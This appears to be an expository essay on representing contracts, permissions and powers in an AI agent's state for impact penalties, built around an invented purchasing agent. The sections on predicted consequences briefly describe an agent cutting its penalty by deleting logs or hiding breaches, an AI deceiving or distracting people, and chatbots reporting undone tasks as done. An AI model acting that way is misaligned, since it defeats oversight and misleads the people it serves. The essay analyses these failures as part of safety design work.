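# Representing obligations, permissions and institutional facts in an AI agent's state for impact measurement

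## What impact penalties compare and what institutions add to the world

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's task reward in proportion to how far the agent's state departs from a reference state, called the baseline. It is meant to keep the agent from changing the rest of the world more than its job requires. Most of the standard examples are physical, such as a robot that should cross a room without knocking over a vase. Software agents that work in offices mostly change obligations, permissions and rights. When an agent signs a contract, gives a contractor access to a file store or lets a cancellation deadline pass, very little changes physically, but somebody now owes money, holds a permission or has lost a right.

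Philosophers call these institutional facts, because only an institution's rules make them true. Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems (groups of people or programs governed by rules that members can break) have been writing such facts in machine-readable form since the 1990s. A designer who wants an impact penalty to cover contracts and permissions needs both bodies of work, which have quite different starting points.

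### The penalised reward

Work on impact penalties usually models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than early ones. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the present state. The shards of a broken vase are already part of it, but a promise leaves no such physical trace, so someone has to decide to include it.

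Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the problem with two small cases. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, the agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible, but only the first has another way to finish the job, at the price of a few extra steps. A flat prohibition on irreversible acts would save the vase and would also rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. So they subtract a penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

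r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the baseline. The deviation measure d calculates how far the agent's state is from the baseline, and β is the weight on that deviation. Strictly, d compares the two states at the next time step, after the action has had its effect. Suppose that walking around the vase reduces the reward by 1 point, that a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5, and that β is 10. The penalty in each case is then 5, which is more than the 1 point the agent gains by walking through the vase and far less than a reward of 50 for the omelette.

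A lot depends on the weight β, and no theory determines its value. For each penalty in each test world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance score that reflected what the designers wanted and that the agent never observed. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but it is less useful to someone deploying an agent, who would already have to know the bad side effects to tune β against them.

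The paper's more lasting contribution was to treat s′ and d as separate choices. Three baselines recur:

- The starting-state baseline is the state the world was in when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

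The inaction policy is the rule that defines "doing nothing". In the simplest version, the agent takes a special no-op action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Two deviation measures dominate the literature, relative reachability and attainable utility. Relative reachability averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Attainable utility is the most reward the agent could still collect under a given reward function, and penalties compare that figure across several such functions. Both measure what the agent could still bring about. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the attainable-utility penalty, argues that preserving these abilities lets designers correct mistakes in reward functions later. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed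 what the corrected goal requires. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified that goal yet. In the paper's small grid-shaped test worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce this caution. The argument depends on a correlation between abilities, however, and the tests found that correlation among crates, vases and conveyor belts. They do not show whether it extends to debts and permissions.

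A more direct approach is to list features of the world and penalise changes in them. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes a 2017 proposal of this kind by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, with billions of features such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the mean luminosity at the poles and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Unlike the other two, the closing price exists only because an exchange has rules about which trades count and when the day ends, but the proposal, as the review describes it, does not treat it differently for that reason.

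### Facts that hold because of rules

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes brute facts from institutional facts, and the stock-exchange example involves both. Brute facts, such as the presence of snow near the summit of Mount Everest, hold without any institution, while institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being a five-dollar bill, require one. Institutional facts depend on human agreement, but they are not matters of taste. Someone who believes a counterfeit bill is genuine is mistaken about the world.

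Searle illustrates how much institutional structure goes unnoticed with a man who orders a beer in a Paris café, drinks it, leaves money on the table and goes. A film of the scene would show everything that happened physically, but not that the beer belonged to the restaurant and never to the waiter, that the customer owes only the listed price even if he never looks at the list, or that the owner holds a licence from the French state. Searle argues that a description of outward behaviour misses this structure altogether. An agent's state that contains only outward events (messages sent, files written) omits much the same structure.

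Rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C" connect the two kinds of fact. In Searle's example, X is a bill issued by the US government's printing bureau, Y is money, and C is the United States. Searle calls such rules constitutive because they make the thing they are about possible. Without the rules of chess, people could push bits of wood around, but there would be no checkmate. Regulative rules apply to activities that exist anyway, as "drive on the right" applies to driving. Computer scientists kept the distinction but mostly speak of constitutive and regulative norms, where regulative norms oblige, permit or forbid.

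Counts-as rules can build on one another. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, a later summary of the theory, Searle gives a chain in which noises count as an English sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a legal contract and the contract as getting married. Along the way people acquire deontic powers, his term for rights and duties that give them reasons to act regardless of what they want. He also amended his earlier account, which required an object for each new status to attach to. Most money is now a record in a bank's computer with no coins or notes behind it, and a corporation is created without any building or group of people turning into it. The amendment matters for contracts made by email, because an exchange of messages can create a contract without any document being the contract.

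The middle layer may not be strictly necessary for specifying who must do what, but it can make norms much easier to change. Boella and van der Torre compare two legal systems in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*. The first simply forbids anyone to enter a fenced field. The second has a constitutive norm that a fenced field counts as the property of whoever fenced it, and a regulative norm that nobody may trespass on property. Both systems classify the same acts as violations, so the category of property is dispensable in principle. But to open up fields beside a river, the first system needs a new permission as an exception to its prohibition. The second can instead add a rule that a riverside field is not property, even if it is fenced. This changes the effect of every norm that mentions property without requiring any of them to be rewritten, which saves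 a great deal of work.

Boella and van der Torre had no reason to consider what this implies for impact penalties. If two rule books agree on every violation but one contains an extra layer of facts, a penalty that counts changed facts could differ for the same act only because of how the rules were written. Anyone who measures change in institutional facts will have to account for this.

### Duties, permissions and powers

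An obligation is something a party must do, and a permission is something it may do. Neither physically restrains the party, so a debtor can fail to pay and still have the obligation. Institutional power, the capacity to change institutional facts by an act, differs from both, though everyday speech also uses "can" for it.

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, distinguish institutional power from both permission and physical capability. Anyone can bang a table with a wooden mallet, but the bang counts as closing a meeting only if the person has the power to close it. They call an act valid when its performer has the relevant power at the time. Similarly, sending a letter with a certain form of words counts as making an offer. They consider it essential to treat the sending and the offering as two acts, because a letter can be sent without an offer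 being made.

Power and permission often occur together, and some institutions link them by rule, but Artikis and colleagues find no fixed relation between them. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, gives a clear example of power without permission. Under canon law, a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but loses permission to use them, so a sacrament he performs is forbidden but still takes effect. Smoking in a place that allows it is the reverse case, because the act is permitted but exercises no institutional power.

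Sileno and colleagues add that ordinary software tends to blur the difference between being able to do something and being permitted to do it. When an administrator grants a privilege on a MySQL database, or writes an "allow" line into a web server's configuration, the entry makes the operation possible and is also treated as permission to perform it. This is harmless as long as nobody is able to do what they should not. But it means that an agent's list of access rights is a poor record of its permissions, and the list does not show whom the agent can bind by contract.

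Contract law contains many such powers. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on the formal analysis of institutions, takes the idea of secondary rules from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. These rules state how people create and change other rules, and they enable a parliament to amend a statute and two citizens to make a contract. Ignoring a regulative norm is a violation, but someone who fails to follow a secondary rule has usually violated nothing, and the attempted change just does not take place.

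### Two literatures that grew up apart

Impact penalties came out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, and out of the worry that designers forget to include things in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues also relate them to the frame problem of 1960s AI, which concerns how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. They cite work on topics such as safe exploration and inverse reward design, but none on norms or institutions. Research on impact penalties continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but replaces the reward-based values with arbitrary scoring functions, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field's usual method as penalising deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

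The other tradition drew on philosophy of language, jurisprudence and logic, and addressed a different practical problem. In an electronic marketplace or an automated auction, the programs belong to different owners with conflicting goals, and nobody can inspect or reprogram them all. Researchers therefore wrote rules that sat outside the programs. In the 2000s, some specified entire "electronic institutions", with roles, permitted exchanges of messages, and the commitments that follow from them. King describes a choice between controlling agents from the bottom up, by programming them, and governing them from the top down, through norms backed by rewards and punishments. An impact penalty is a very pure form of bottom-up control, because it is a term inside a single agent's reward. Someone running an auction needs to know whether a bid was valid and whether the bidder kept the rules, but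 rarely needs to know how much the bidder changed the world, so this tradition did not need a baseline.

No published system appears to compute relative reachability or attainable utility over a state that contains contracts and duties. Applying these measures to such a state would combine existing methods that may not work together.

The practical reason to attempt it has become stronger now that language models send email and edit records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 such models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and counted unauthorised actions with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting someone the user had not intended. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Whether an action is authorised is a deontic property, meaning that it depends on what the agent was permitted to do, so the benchmark's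 checker already needs a few institutional facts for each task. The checker uses these facts to mark finished runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most work on side effects in language-model agents likewise happens at evaluation time. An impact penalty would need the same facts while the agent is still choosing its actions.

### The purchasing agent

One invented case will connect the two sets of ideas. Its rules are also invented, but they are loosely modelled on commercial practice. They do not represent any country's contract law.

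A company has an AI agent that buys office supplies. A supplier has offered it forty chairs for 8,000 euros, and the offer stays open until Friday. The agent can email the supplier either to request a quote on some desks or to accept the offer for the chairs.

The request creates no duty, so the supplier may answer or not. Counts-as rules begin to stack at the acceptance. An email with words of acceptance, sent from an address that the company has registered with the supplier, counts as an acceptance if it arrives while the offer is open. Accepting an open offer in turn counts as making a contract. Once there is a contract, regulative norms require the supplier to deliver the chairs and the company to pay 8,000 euros within thirty days of delivery.

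As with the former priest, the agent's power to accept the offer is separate from its permission to do so. Suppose the company's internal policy forbids the agent to spend more than 10,000 euros without a manager's approval, and the supplier doesn't know about the policy. If the chairs cost 12,000 euros and the agent accepts without approval, it has done something forbidden, but the company still owes the supplier 12,000 euros. Now suppose a manager has approved the purchase, but the agent emails its acceptance on Saturday. The agent had permission, but there is no contract, because the offer lapsed on Friday and the agent's power to accept it ended then.

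The two original messages look almost the same in the mail system. They have the same sender and recipient, are about equally long, and each add one line to the sent mail folder. The folder looks equally clean whichever message the agent deletes. Deleting the request leaves hardly any trace of the episode on the company's side, but the company still has to pay for forty chairs if the agent deletes the acceptance.

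## Checking whether a penalty can see an obligation

A designer can check on paper whether a proposed penalty would distinguish those two emails. The designer writes down two histories, each a complete sequence of events, that are as alike as possible except that one creates a duty, and then works out the state description the agent would have at the end of each. If the descriptions are identical, the penalty has failed. If they differ, the designer calculates the penalty for each history and checks whether the numbers differ too.

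Two histories with different duties can be closely matched but not physically identical, because under fixed rules the same physical details would produce the same duties. The histories must therefore differ physically, even if only by a few words or a time of arrival. The test shows whether the state records that difference.

Several pairs are better than one. A penalty could separate a request for a quote from an acceptance by their wording alone. A harder pair uses the same acceptance, word for word, but it arrives on Friday in one history and on Saturday, after the offer has lapsed, in the other. A control pair that involves no new duty, such as a curt request for a quote and a polite one, is also useful because any difference in the penalty would show that it is measuring writing style.

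### Why the deviation measure cannot make up for a missing fact

Suppose the agent's state records only how many emails it has sent. Write φ for the function that turns a history into a state, h₁ for the history with the quote request and h₂ for the history with the acceptance. Then

φ(h₁) = φ(h₂) = s = "one email sent"

The penalty is β · d(s; s′), where the deviation measure d depends only on the current state s and the baseline s′. Both histories have the same current state. They also have the same baseline, whichever of the three the designer uses, because each baseline is computed from a point before the email goes out, and the histories are identical until then. The two penalties are therefore equal for any d and β.

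Looking ahead does not help if the model represents two situations as the same state. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase on a conveyor belt that will break two steps later, Krakovna and colleagues compare inaction rollouts, the sequences of states that would follow if the agent did nothing more. But a rollout starts from a state, so identical states have the same rollouts, or the same probability of each rollout if chance plays a part. In such a model, the supplier is exactly as likely to deliver forty chairs after a question about desks as after the acceptance. A simulator that stores the email's text could predict different deliveries, but then its memory is the real state description, and the designer should run the test on that. Turner and colleagues' definition allows a small exception, because the reward functions behind attainable utility can depend on actions as well as states.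 In their experiments, however, those functions depended on states alone.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), the proposal with billions of features, makes this merging of histories explicit. It sorts possible worlds into cells, treating two worlds as equivalent if they agree on every chosen variable. In one version, the penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. A world with the chair contract and a world without it can share a cell unless some variable tracks the contract. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the number of variables to close such gaps, and the variables need not be well defined. The Shanghai closing price could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. This is reasonable for their purpose of making it very hard for a superintelligent AI to gain great power without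 affecting something on the list. But a debt of 8,000 euros affects very little else, so a designer who cares about it will have to list it explicitly.

### Dependence on the description of the state

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early paper on impact penalties, warned that penalties on change "may be very sensitive to the representation of the state" and to the choice of distance. Its example is a spinning fan, which changes the state constantly if the state records the angle of the blades, but not at all if it records only that the fan is on. Obligations raise the same problem. A state that records "payment due on 30 June" stays the same until somebody pays, whereas one that records "28 days left to pay" changes every day, even though the debt is the same.

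Others have wanted a measure without this weakness. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI safety, asks for a single impact metric that applies whether the AI models the world in atoms, quarks or something like chess moves. Turner once proposed a similar criterion, that an agent doing the same things with the same effects should get roughly the same penalty however it represents them. Turner no longer endorses the list that included this criterion.

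A measure that must give the same verdict under every permitted representation would ignore any fact that one of them leaves out. The request and the acceptance must get the same penalty under the representation that counts emails, so they would also have to get the same penalty under one that records the contract. The requirement therefore makes sense only among representations that already contain what matters. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a later essay by Turner, comes close to this position. It rules out a description in which "everything is a single state" and accepts any that can represent what people care about. Naiff and Goel also make people's concerns the standard, because any action changes the world in a vast number of ways at the atomic level and most of them are insignificant.

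Within that limit, invariance is desirable. If two rule books agree on every violation but divide up the facts differently, a designer would want the penalty to be the same under both.

The representation may also change after deployment. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an advanced AI system might predict consequences better if it revised its own features, and that designers would then have no control over how fine-grained those features were. A penalty that passes the paired-history test once could fail it later, so designers would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes.

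### Whether predicted consequences are enough

Someone could accept the proof and still argue that deontic facts need not be added, because obligations matter only through what people later do about them. The supplier delivers the chairs, sends an invoice, refuses the next order or sues, and the company pays or doesn't. A good enough model of brute facts would predict these events, and the penalty could measure the predicted events directly. Designers would not have to write down a theory of contract law, which they would probably get partly wrong. One commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* goes further and argues that a useful impact measure would come "for free", because any useful agent will already represent the world in roughly the terms that matter, ignoring the air it displaces and attending to people.

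This argument holds for many obligations. If the supplier is nearly certain to deliver and the company to pay, and both happen within the period the model covers, a separate entry for the contract adds little to the prediction. The argument is weaker when parties don't do what they are obliged to do.

Some duties have no consequences because nobody enforces them. Suppose the agent orders fabric samples on terms that oblige the company to return them, but the supplier never asks for them back and behaves exactly as if the duty did not exist. A defender of the predictive approach can argue that a duty nobody will ever act on is not worth a penalty. That position is coherent, and the disagreement is more about values than modelling. A company that wants to honour its obligations even when nobody enforces them will need a penalty that covers them.

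Breaches that nobody discovers are a more serious problem, because the agent can influence whether anyone discovers them. If it sends the supplier's confidential price list to a competitor, and the penalty depends on how people react, it can reduce the penalty by deleting the log. In the comments on Turner's essay, one reader similarly argues that an AI that preserves people's estimates of what they can attain, instead of what they really can attain, has a reason to deceive them. Turner adds the example of an AI that distracts a driver who is about to notice that they are driving off a cliff, because noticing would lower the driver's estimate.

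A stricter standard of detection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider treating an AI's impact as low if an observer could barely tell from later evidence whether it was ever switched on, just as a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record probably had little impact. This imagined observer has unlimited reasoning power and data about the world perhaps fifty years later, so it could find a log file that the supplier would never see. But a breach that leaves no trace adds nothing to the penalty, and the AI can still lower the penalty by destroying traces.

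Some consequences come too late for the penalty calculation to include them. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested looked nine steps ahead and used a discount factor of 0.996 per step, which suited small test worlds where an episode lasted at most twenty steps. If a purchasing agent took one step an hour, looking nine steps ahead from noon would take it only to 9 p.m. At the same discount, a payment thirty days away would count for about 6% of its value, and a lawsuit a year away for almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing rollouts at a single future step misses any effect that comes later. Their own formula covers all future steps, but it also discounts them. A designer can lengthen the horizon, but this takes more computation and makes the predictions less reliable. Recording an obligation in the state avoids much of this problem, because the obligation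 exists from the day the agent accepts the offer and can be included in the penalty then.

If a Markov model correctly predicts that the supplier will deliver chairs after the acceptance email but not after the request email, it must be in different states after the two emails, because its state is its only record of the past. So something in the state already represents the contract, whatever the designers call it. It may be a stored inbox or a pattern in the internal numbers of a learned model.

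Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) met a similar problem in *Epistemic Side Effects*, which extends side-effect avoidance to what people know and believe. People act on what they have observed, so they had to add the person's observation history to the physical state. In one experiment, this led a robot to walk around a wet-floor sign that it would otherwise have knocked over. But their method represents beliefs only implicitly, through the rewards the person can expect, and they acknowledge that it cannot directly penalise causing a false belief.

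The Markov argument also has a limit, because a model can merge two histories without losing predictive accuracy if the same events will follow both with the same probabilities. The model would have to keep the chair contract, but it could drop the duty to return the samples and any breach that is certain to stay hidden. So a good predictive model doesn't need to encode the duties that the predictive approach handles worst. A designer who wants the penalty to cover them has to add them deliberately.

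### Recording a fact and giving it weight

An agent built on a language model usually keeps the text of its correspondence, so it will pass the first half of the test on most pairs, but the second half is harder. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) distinguishes between observing an effect and recognising it as a side effect. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable, and so have no reason to avoid making them.

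The general formula that Krakovna and colleagues give for deviation measures keeps the two things apart:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

The sum runs over sources of value x, which are possible states in relative reachability and reward functions in attainable utility. Vₓ is the value of a state with respect to x, f turns a difference in value into a contribution to the penalty, and wₓ is the weight of x. A contract can affect the penalty only if the states s and s′ record it and at least one source of value that depends on it has a nonzero weight. Both standard measures weight all their sources equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest unequal weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, as future work.

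*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses zero weights to train agents to control chosen variables while leaving the rest alone. Its penalty is a weighted distance between the starting state and the current one. The chosen variables stay in the state but have a weight of zero, so changing them adds nothing to the penalty. The other weights are adjusted for each variable's range, so that each of those variables has the same maximum effect on the penalty. This is sensible when nobody knows which variables matter, but with institutional facts, losing a yes-or-no permission to enter the car park could add as much to the penalty as moving the company's debt from zero to the top of its range.

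A yes-or-no entry also fails to show how large an obligation is. Amodei and colleagues raise the same problem when they consider penalising empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. A button that can cut the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment. Likewise, "The company is bound by this contract" is one bit, whether the contract is for forty chairs or a ten-year lease.

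Counting facts without valuing them can push the agent towards the worse option. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty gives the system an incentive to choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more harmless oxygen, and no adjustment of the overall penalty weight fixes this. Similarly, under a penalty on the number of new obligations, guaranteeing another firm's entire debt would incur a smaller penalty than placing three orders for paper.

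The weights also have to reflect who bears the burden. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility protects the agent's own options. So even if the agent perfectly predicts a payment of 8,000 euros, the payment affects the penalty only by changing those options, and that change has no fixed relation to what the debt costs the company.

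## Choosing which duties, permissions and powers to record

A designer who has to list institutional facts by hand would probably start with debts. A list of debts distinguishes requesting a quote from accepting it, but it omits a lot, including the power to accept an offer. Suppose the company can buy forty chairs for 8,000 euros by sending one email by Friday, while other suppliers charge 9,500 euros for similar chairs. If the company needs chairs, that option is worth about 1,500 euros. If the agent lets the offer lapse, the company owes nothing before or after, so the list of debts stays the same. But the company has lost a power, and an impact penalty can register that loss only if the state records powers.

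### Hohfeld's eight positions

The usual vocabulary for such entries comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who complained in the 1910s that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars widely accept his system but disagree about its details. The system has eight positions in four pairs, and whenever one party holds one position in a pair, another party holds the other.

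| One party's position | The other party's position |
|---|---|
| **Claim:** once there is a contract, the company has a claim that the supplier deliver the chairs. | **Duty:** the supplier owes the company delivery. |
| **Privilege:** before it accepts, the company is free to buy its chairs elsewhere. | **No-claim:** the supplier has no claim that the company avoid its competitors. |
| **Power:** until Friday, the company can make a contract by accepting the offer. | **Liability:** the supplier can acquire a duty to deliver through an email that it did not write. |
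| **Immunity:** once there is a contract, the price the company owes is safe from a unilateral increase. | **Disability:** the supplier cannot raise that price by its own decision. |

"Liability" here means exposure to somebody else's power, and it need not involve a debt. Markovich (2019) uses jury service as an example in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*. A US state can summon its citizens to serve, so most of them have a liability even when they have no duty to appear, whereas Markovich, a Hungarian citizen, has neither the liability nor the duty.

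A record does not need eight kinds of entry, because some positions follow from others. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, sets out the relations semi-formally, adapting a scheme by the legal theorist Lars Lindahl:

Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F)

Privilege(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F)

The first line means that x has a claim against y that y do F exactly when y owes x a duty to do F. The second means that x has a privilege towards y to do F exactly when x does not owe y a duty to refrain from F. Because of the "not" inside the second formula, a company whose contract requires it to pay 8,000 euros loses the privilege of not paying but keeps the privilege of paying. A penalty that counted only acts the company may no longer perform would therefore omit this loss.

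If the record contains the supplier's duty to deliver, with both parties named, it already contains the company's claim. A designer who entered both and then penalised the number of changed entries would count the same fact twice. The same is true of a power and its matching liability. A privilege is the absence of a duty and an immunity is the absence of a power, so a very compact record could contain only duties and powers, provided that anything not entered is taken not to hold. Artikis and Pitt's tutorial *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems* also lists permission as a basic concept, alongside obligation and institutional power.

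A record that leaves out powers would miss other changes besides lapsed offers. If the agent registers the company with five more suppliers that accept orders by email, the company owes nothing new, but a mistaken email can now bind it to any of them. If the agent signs terms that let a supplier change its prices on a week's notice, the list of duties stays the same that day, but the company has given up its immunity to such changes.

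Leaving out the other party loses a different kind of information. Markovich insists that all eight positions are held towards a particular party, and notes that formal work often ignores this for positions other than claims and duties. If the company promises one supplier that it will buy chairs from nobody else, it loses its freedom to buy elsewhere only with respect to that supplier. An entry that reads "must not buy chairs elsewhere" without naming the supplier doesn't show whom such a purchase would wrong, or whose consent would make it acceptable.

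### Why permission and power need separate entries

The earlier purchasing agent examples show that an agent can have either permission or power without the other. The agent's unapproved 12,000-euro purchase still binds the company, while its approved acceptance arrives too late to make a contract.

Suppose the designer had used a single entry, "allowed to accept", to predict what an acceptance does. For the 12,000-euro purchase the entry would be false, so the agent's model would predict that no contract follows, and the penalty would leave out the purchase the company most wanted it to cover. On Saturday the entry would be true, so the agent would be penalized for a debt that does not exist, and it might stop looking for chairs because its model contained an order for forty.

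The state should also represent practical possibility separately from permission and power. In an example that Sergot takes from the logician David Makinson, a person has the power to effect a marriage but has neither permission nor any practical possibility of doing so. The agent's ordinary state will usually cover this, for instance with an entry that the mail server is down.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published the standard computer science analysis of power in 1996. They treat power as a special case of counts-as that applies only to particular acts, agents and circumstances. For example, a secretary's signature can count as the employer's. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, emphasise that an attempt to exercise a power can fail. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has tried to bid, and the auction's rules determine whether the attempt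 succeeds. Those rules have exceptions, so a raised hand may count as a bid, but perhaps not if the person is also scratching his head.

So a yes-or-no entry is rarely enough for a power. In *Allowed, or enabled*, Sileno and colleagues compare permission with power and take three dimensions of power from H. L. A. Hart: who qualifies to use it, in what form, and which rights and duties its use can change. For the chairs, these would be the company's registered address, an email with words of acceptance that arrives before the offer lapses, and a contract for forty chairs at 8,000 euros. Markovich would add the party whose position changes, which accounts built on counts-as tend to leave implicit. Without that field, the agent's model would include the right conditions for a valid acceptance but not whom the acceptance binds.

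### Explicit permission and silence

The economical record of duties and powers omits permissions that someone has explicitly given. Suppose the company's policy does not mention second-hand furniture, so the agent may buy it only in the sense that nobody has told it not to. If a manager then writes to say that it may, the list of prohibitions stays the same, and the record does not show that the manager gave permission.

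The message can still make a difference. Sileno and colleagues collect several protections that legal theorists attach to an explicit permission, using the freedom to marry as an example. Other people must not interfere with the act. Lower-ranking rule-makers cannot issue rules that conflict with the permission. If the act needs the institution's cooperation, the holder also gets a power to require it, because the freedom to marry is of little use if no registrar has to register the marriage.

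The second protection matters most for the purchasing agent. If the facilities department, which ranks below the manager, later bans second-hand furniture, the ban applies to an agent that was relying only on the absence of a prohibition, but may not apply to one that has the manager's message. The same ban can therefore affect two situations differently even if their existing prohibitions are identical. A record without explicit permissions would also fail to show that the manager had withdrawn the message, since no prohibition would replace it.

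Not every explicit permission comes with all of these protections. A manager can allow the agent to buy the last forty chairs in a sale without promising to stop a colleague from buying them first. The entry should therefore record who gave the permission and which protections come with it. Deriving the protections automatically is risky. Sileno and colleagues wrote a program that derives what follows from a stated freedom. In one test, either of two people could bring about the marriage of one of them. The program correctly derived that the outsider must not do so, but it wrongly derived the same prohibition for the person getting married, because the formalism could not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate performers of an act. Sileno and colleagues list this as a limitation to fix.

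### Commitments and how they end

A contractual duty has conditions and a deadline as well as two parties. Researchers on multi-agent systems usually record it as a commitment. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, a study of promises made by chatbots, write it as a tuple, following earlier work by Munindar Singh and by Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

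The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ frees the debtor. In the company's commitment to pay for the chairs, x is the company, y is the supplier, α is the payment of 8,000 euros, φ is delivery, δis the thirty days after delivery, and ρ is a waiver by the supplier. Each field affects what the agent's model predicts. Without φ, the company would seem to owe the money before delivery, and without δ, its payment could never be late.

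The commitment comes into being when the acceptance arrives, but at that point it is only conditional. Delivery makes the payment due. From then on, the commitment can develop in several ways:

- **Discharge:** the company pays.
- **Release:** the supplier waives the debt.
- **Cancellation:** the company withdraws, perhaps under a clause that lets it do so for a fee.
- **Violation:** the thirty days pass without payment.

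Release and cancellation both end a commitment without performance, but in a release the creditor gives up its claim, while in a cancellation the debtor withdraws unilaterally. A record that marked both as "ended" would not distinguish an agent that negotiated its way out of a contract from one that abandoned it. A small physical act can be enough for a release. Governatori and Rotolo mention that destroying a receipt may count as freeing the debtor from the obligation. Where such a rule applied, an agent that deleted a receipt while tidying a folder could release someone from a debt owed to the agent's own company.

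When a software agent promises that another party will act, the debtor field should list that party only if some rule gives the agent power over it. Tang and colleagues recall a standard result from this literature, that an agent cannot directly commit another agent. For example, if the purchasing agent writes in an email that "our warehouse will unload the lorry", the warehouse acquires a duty only if such a rule exists.

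A commitment can also exist when the debtor cannot carry it out. Tang and colleagues gave language models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about their own runtime, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something they could not do or by reporting it as already done. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. In *On the Interactional Meaning of Fundamental Legal Concepts*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers make a related distinction by separating the duty to deliver from the power to deliver in their model of a sale. A farmer can sell next year's harvest before it exists. If the record also shows whether the debtor has the means to perform, a penalty can be larger for a promise the agent cannot keep than for an ordinary one.

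### Duties that arise from a breach

Violating a duty often does not end it, although violation appears in the list above. In the sale model, the duty to pay lasts until the buyer pays, and a failure to pay gives the seller a new power to enforce payment. Contracts commonly add new duties after a violation as well. Suppose the terms for the chairs require a late fee of 100 euros, and the company has not paid by the thirty-first day after delivery. The company still owes 8,000 euros and now also owes the fee, and the supplier can take steps to enforce the debt. Deontic logicians call the duty to pay the fee a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has violated another duty.

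The simplest way to record a breach is a flag that switches to "violated". It has a respectable ancestor in logic. Sergot describes a reduction, named after the logician Alan Ross Anderson, that defines obligation with a single constant S, meaning that a violation or something bad has occurred:

OF ↔ □(¬F → S)

On this definition, F is obligatory when the absence of F necessarily implies S. The definition is useful for studying the logic of obligation, but S would make a poor state variable for an impact penalty. S becomes true when the company misses the payment deadline, and it does not change if the company then fails to pay the late fee or breaks its contracts with three other suppliers. A penalty on S covers only the first breach, so once an agent has missed one deadline, the penalty gives it no further reason to meet the rest. Resetting S when the company pays the fee would not help,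 because this would also clear the unrelated breaches.

Lindahl proposed replacing the constant S with statements of the form W(y, x), which means that y is wronged by x. The company then owes the supplier payment when non-payment necessarily means that the company wrongs the supplier. S can be calculated from these statements, since a wrong to anybody is a violation, but S does not show who wronged whom. The statements distinguish the supplier of the chairs from the other three, but they do not distinguish two breaches against the same supplier. It is safest to give every commitment its own status and to link each late fee to the breach that caused it, so that the record can show an unpaid invoice with a paid fee, or the reverse.

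### Whose positions, in how much detail, and for how long

A record of only the agent's own positions would be nearly useless for the purchase, because it is the company that owes the 8,000 euros. Tang and colleagues similarly treat an email that an agent drafts for its user as carrying no commitment of the agent's own. The agent does hold permissions and powers, but these relate to different parties. Its duty to stay below 10,000 euros is owed to the company, so overspending wrongs the company and not the supplier. The record therefore has to cover at least the agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

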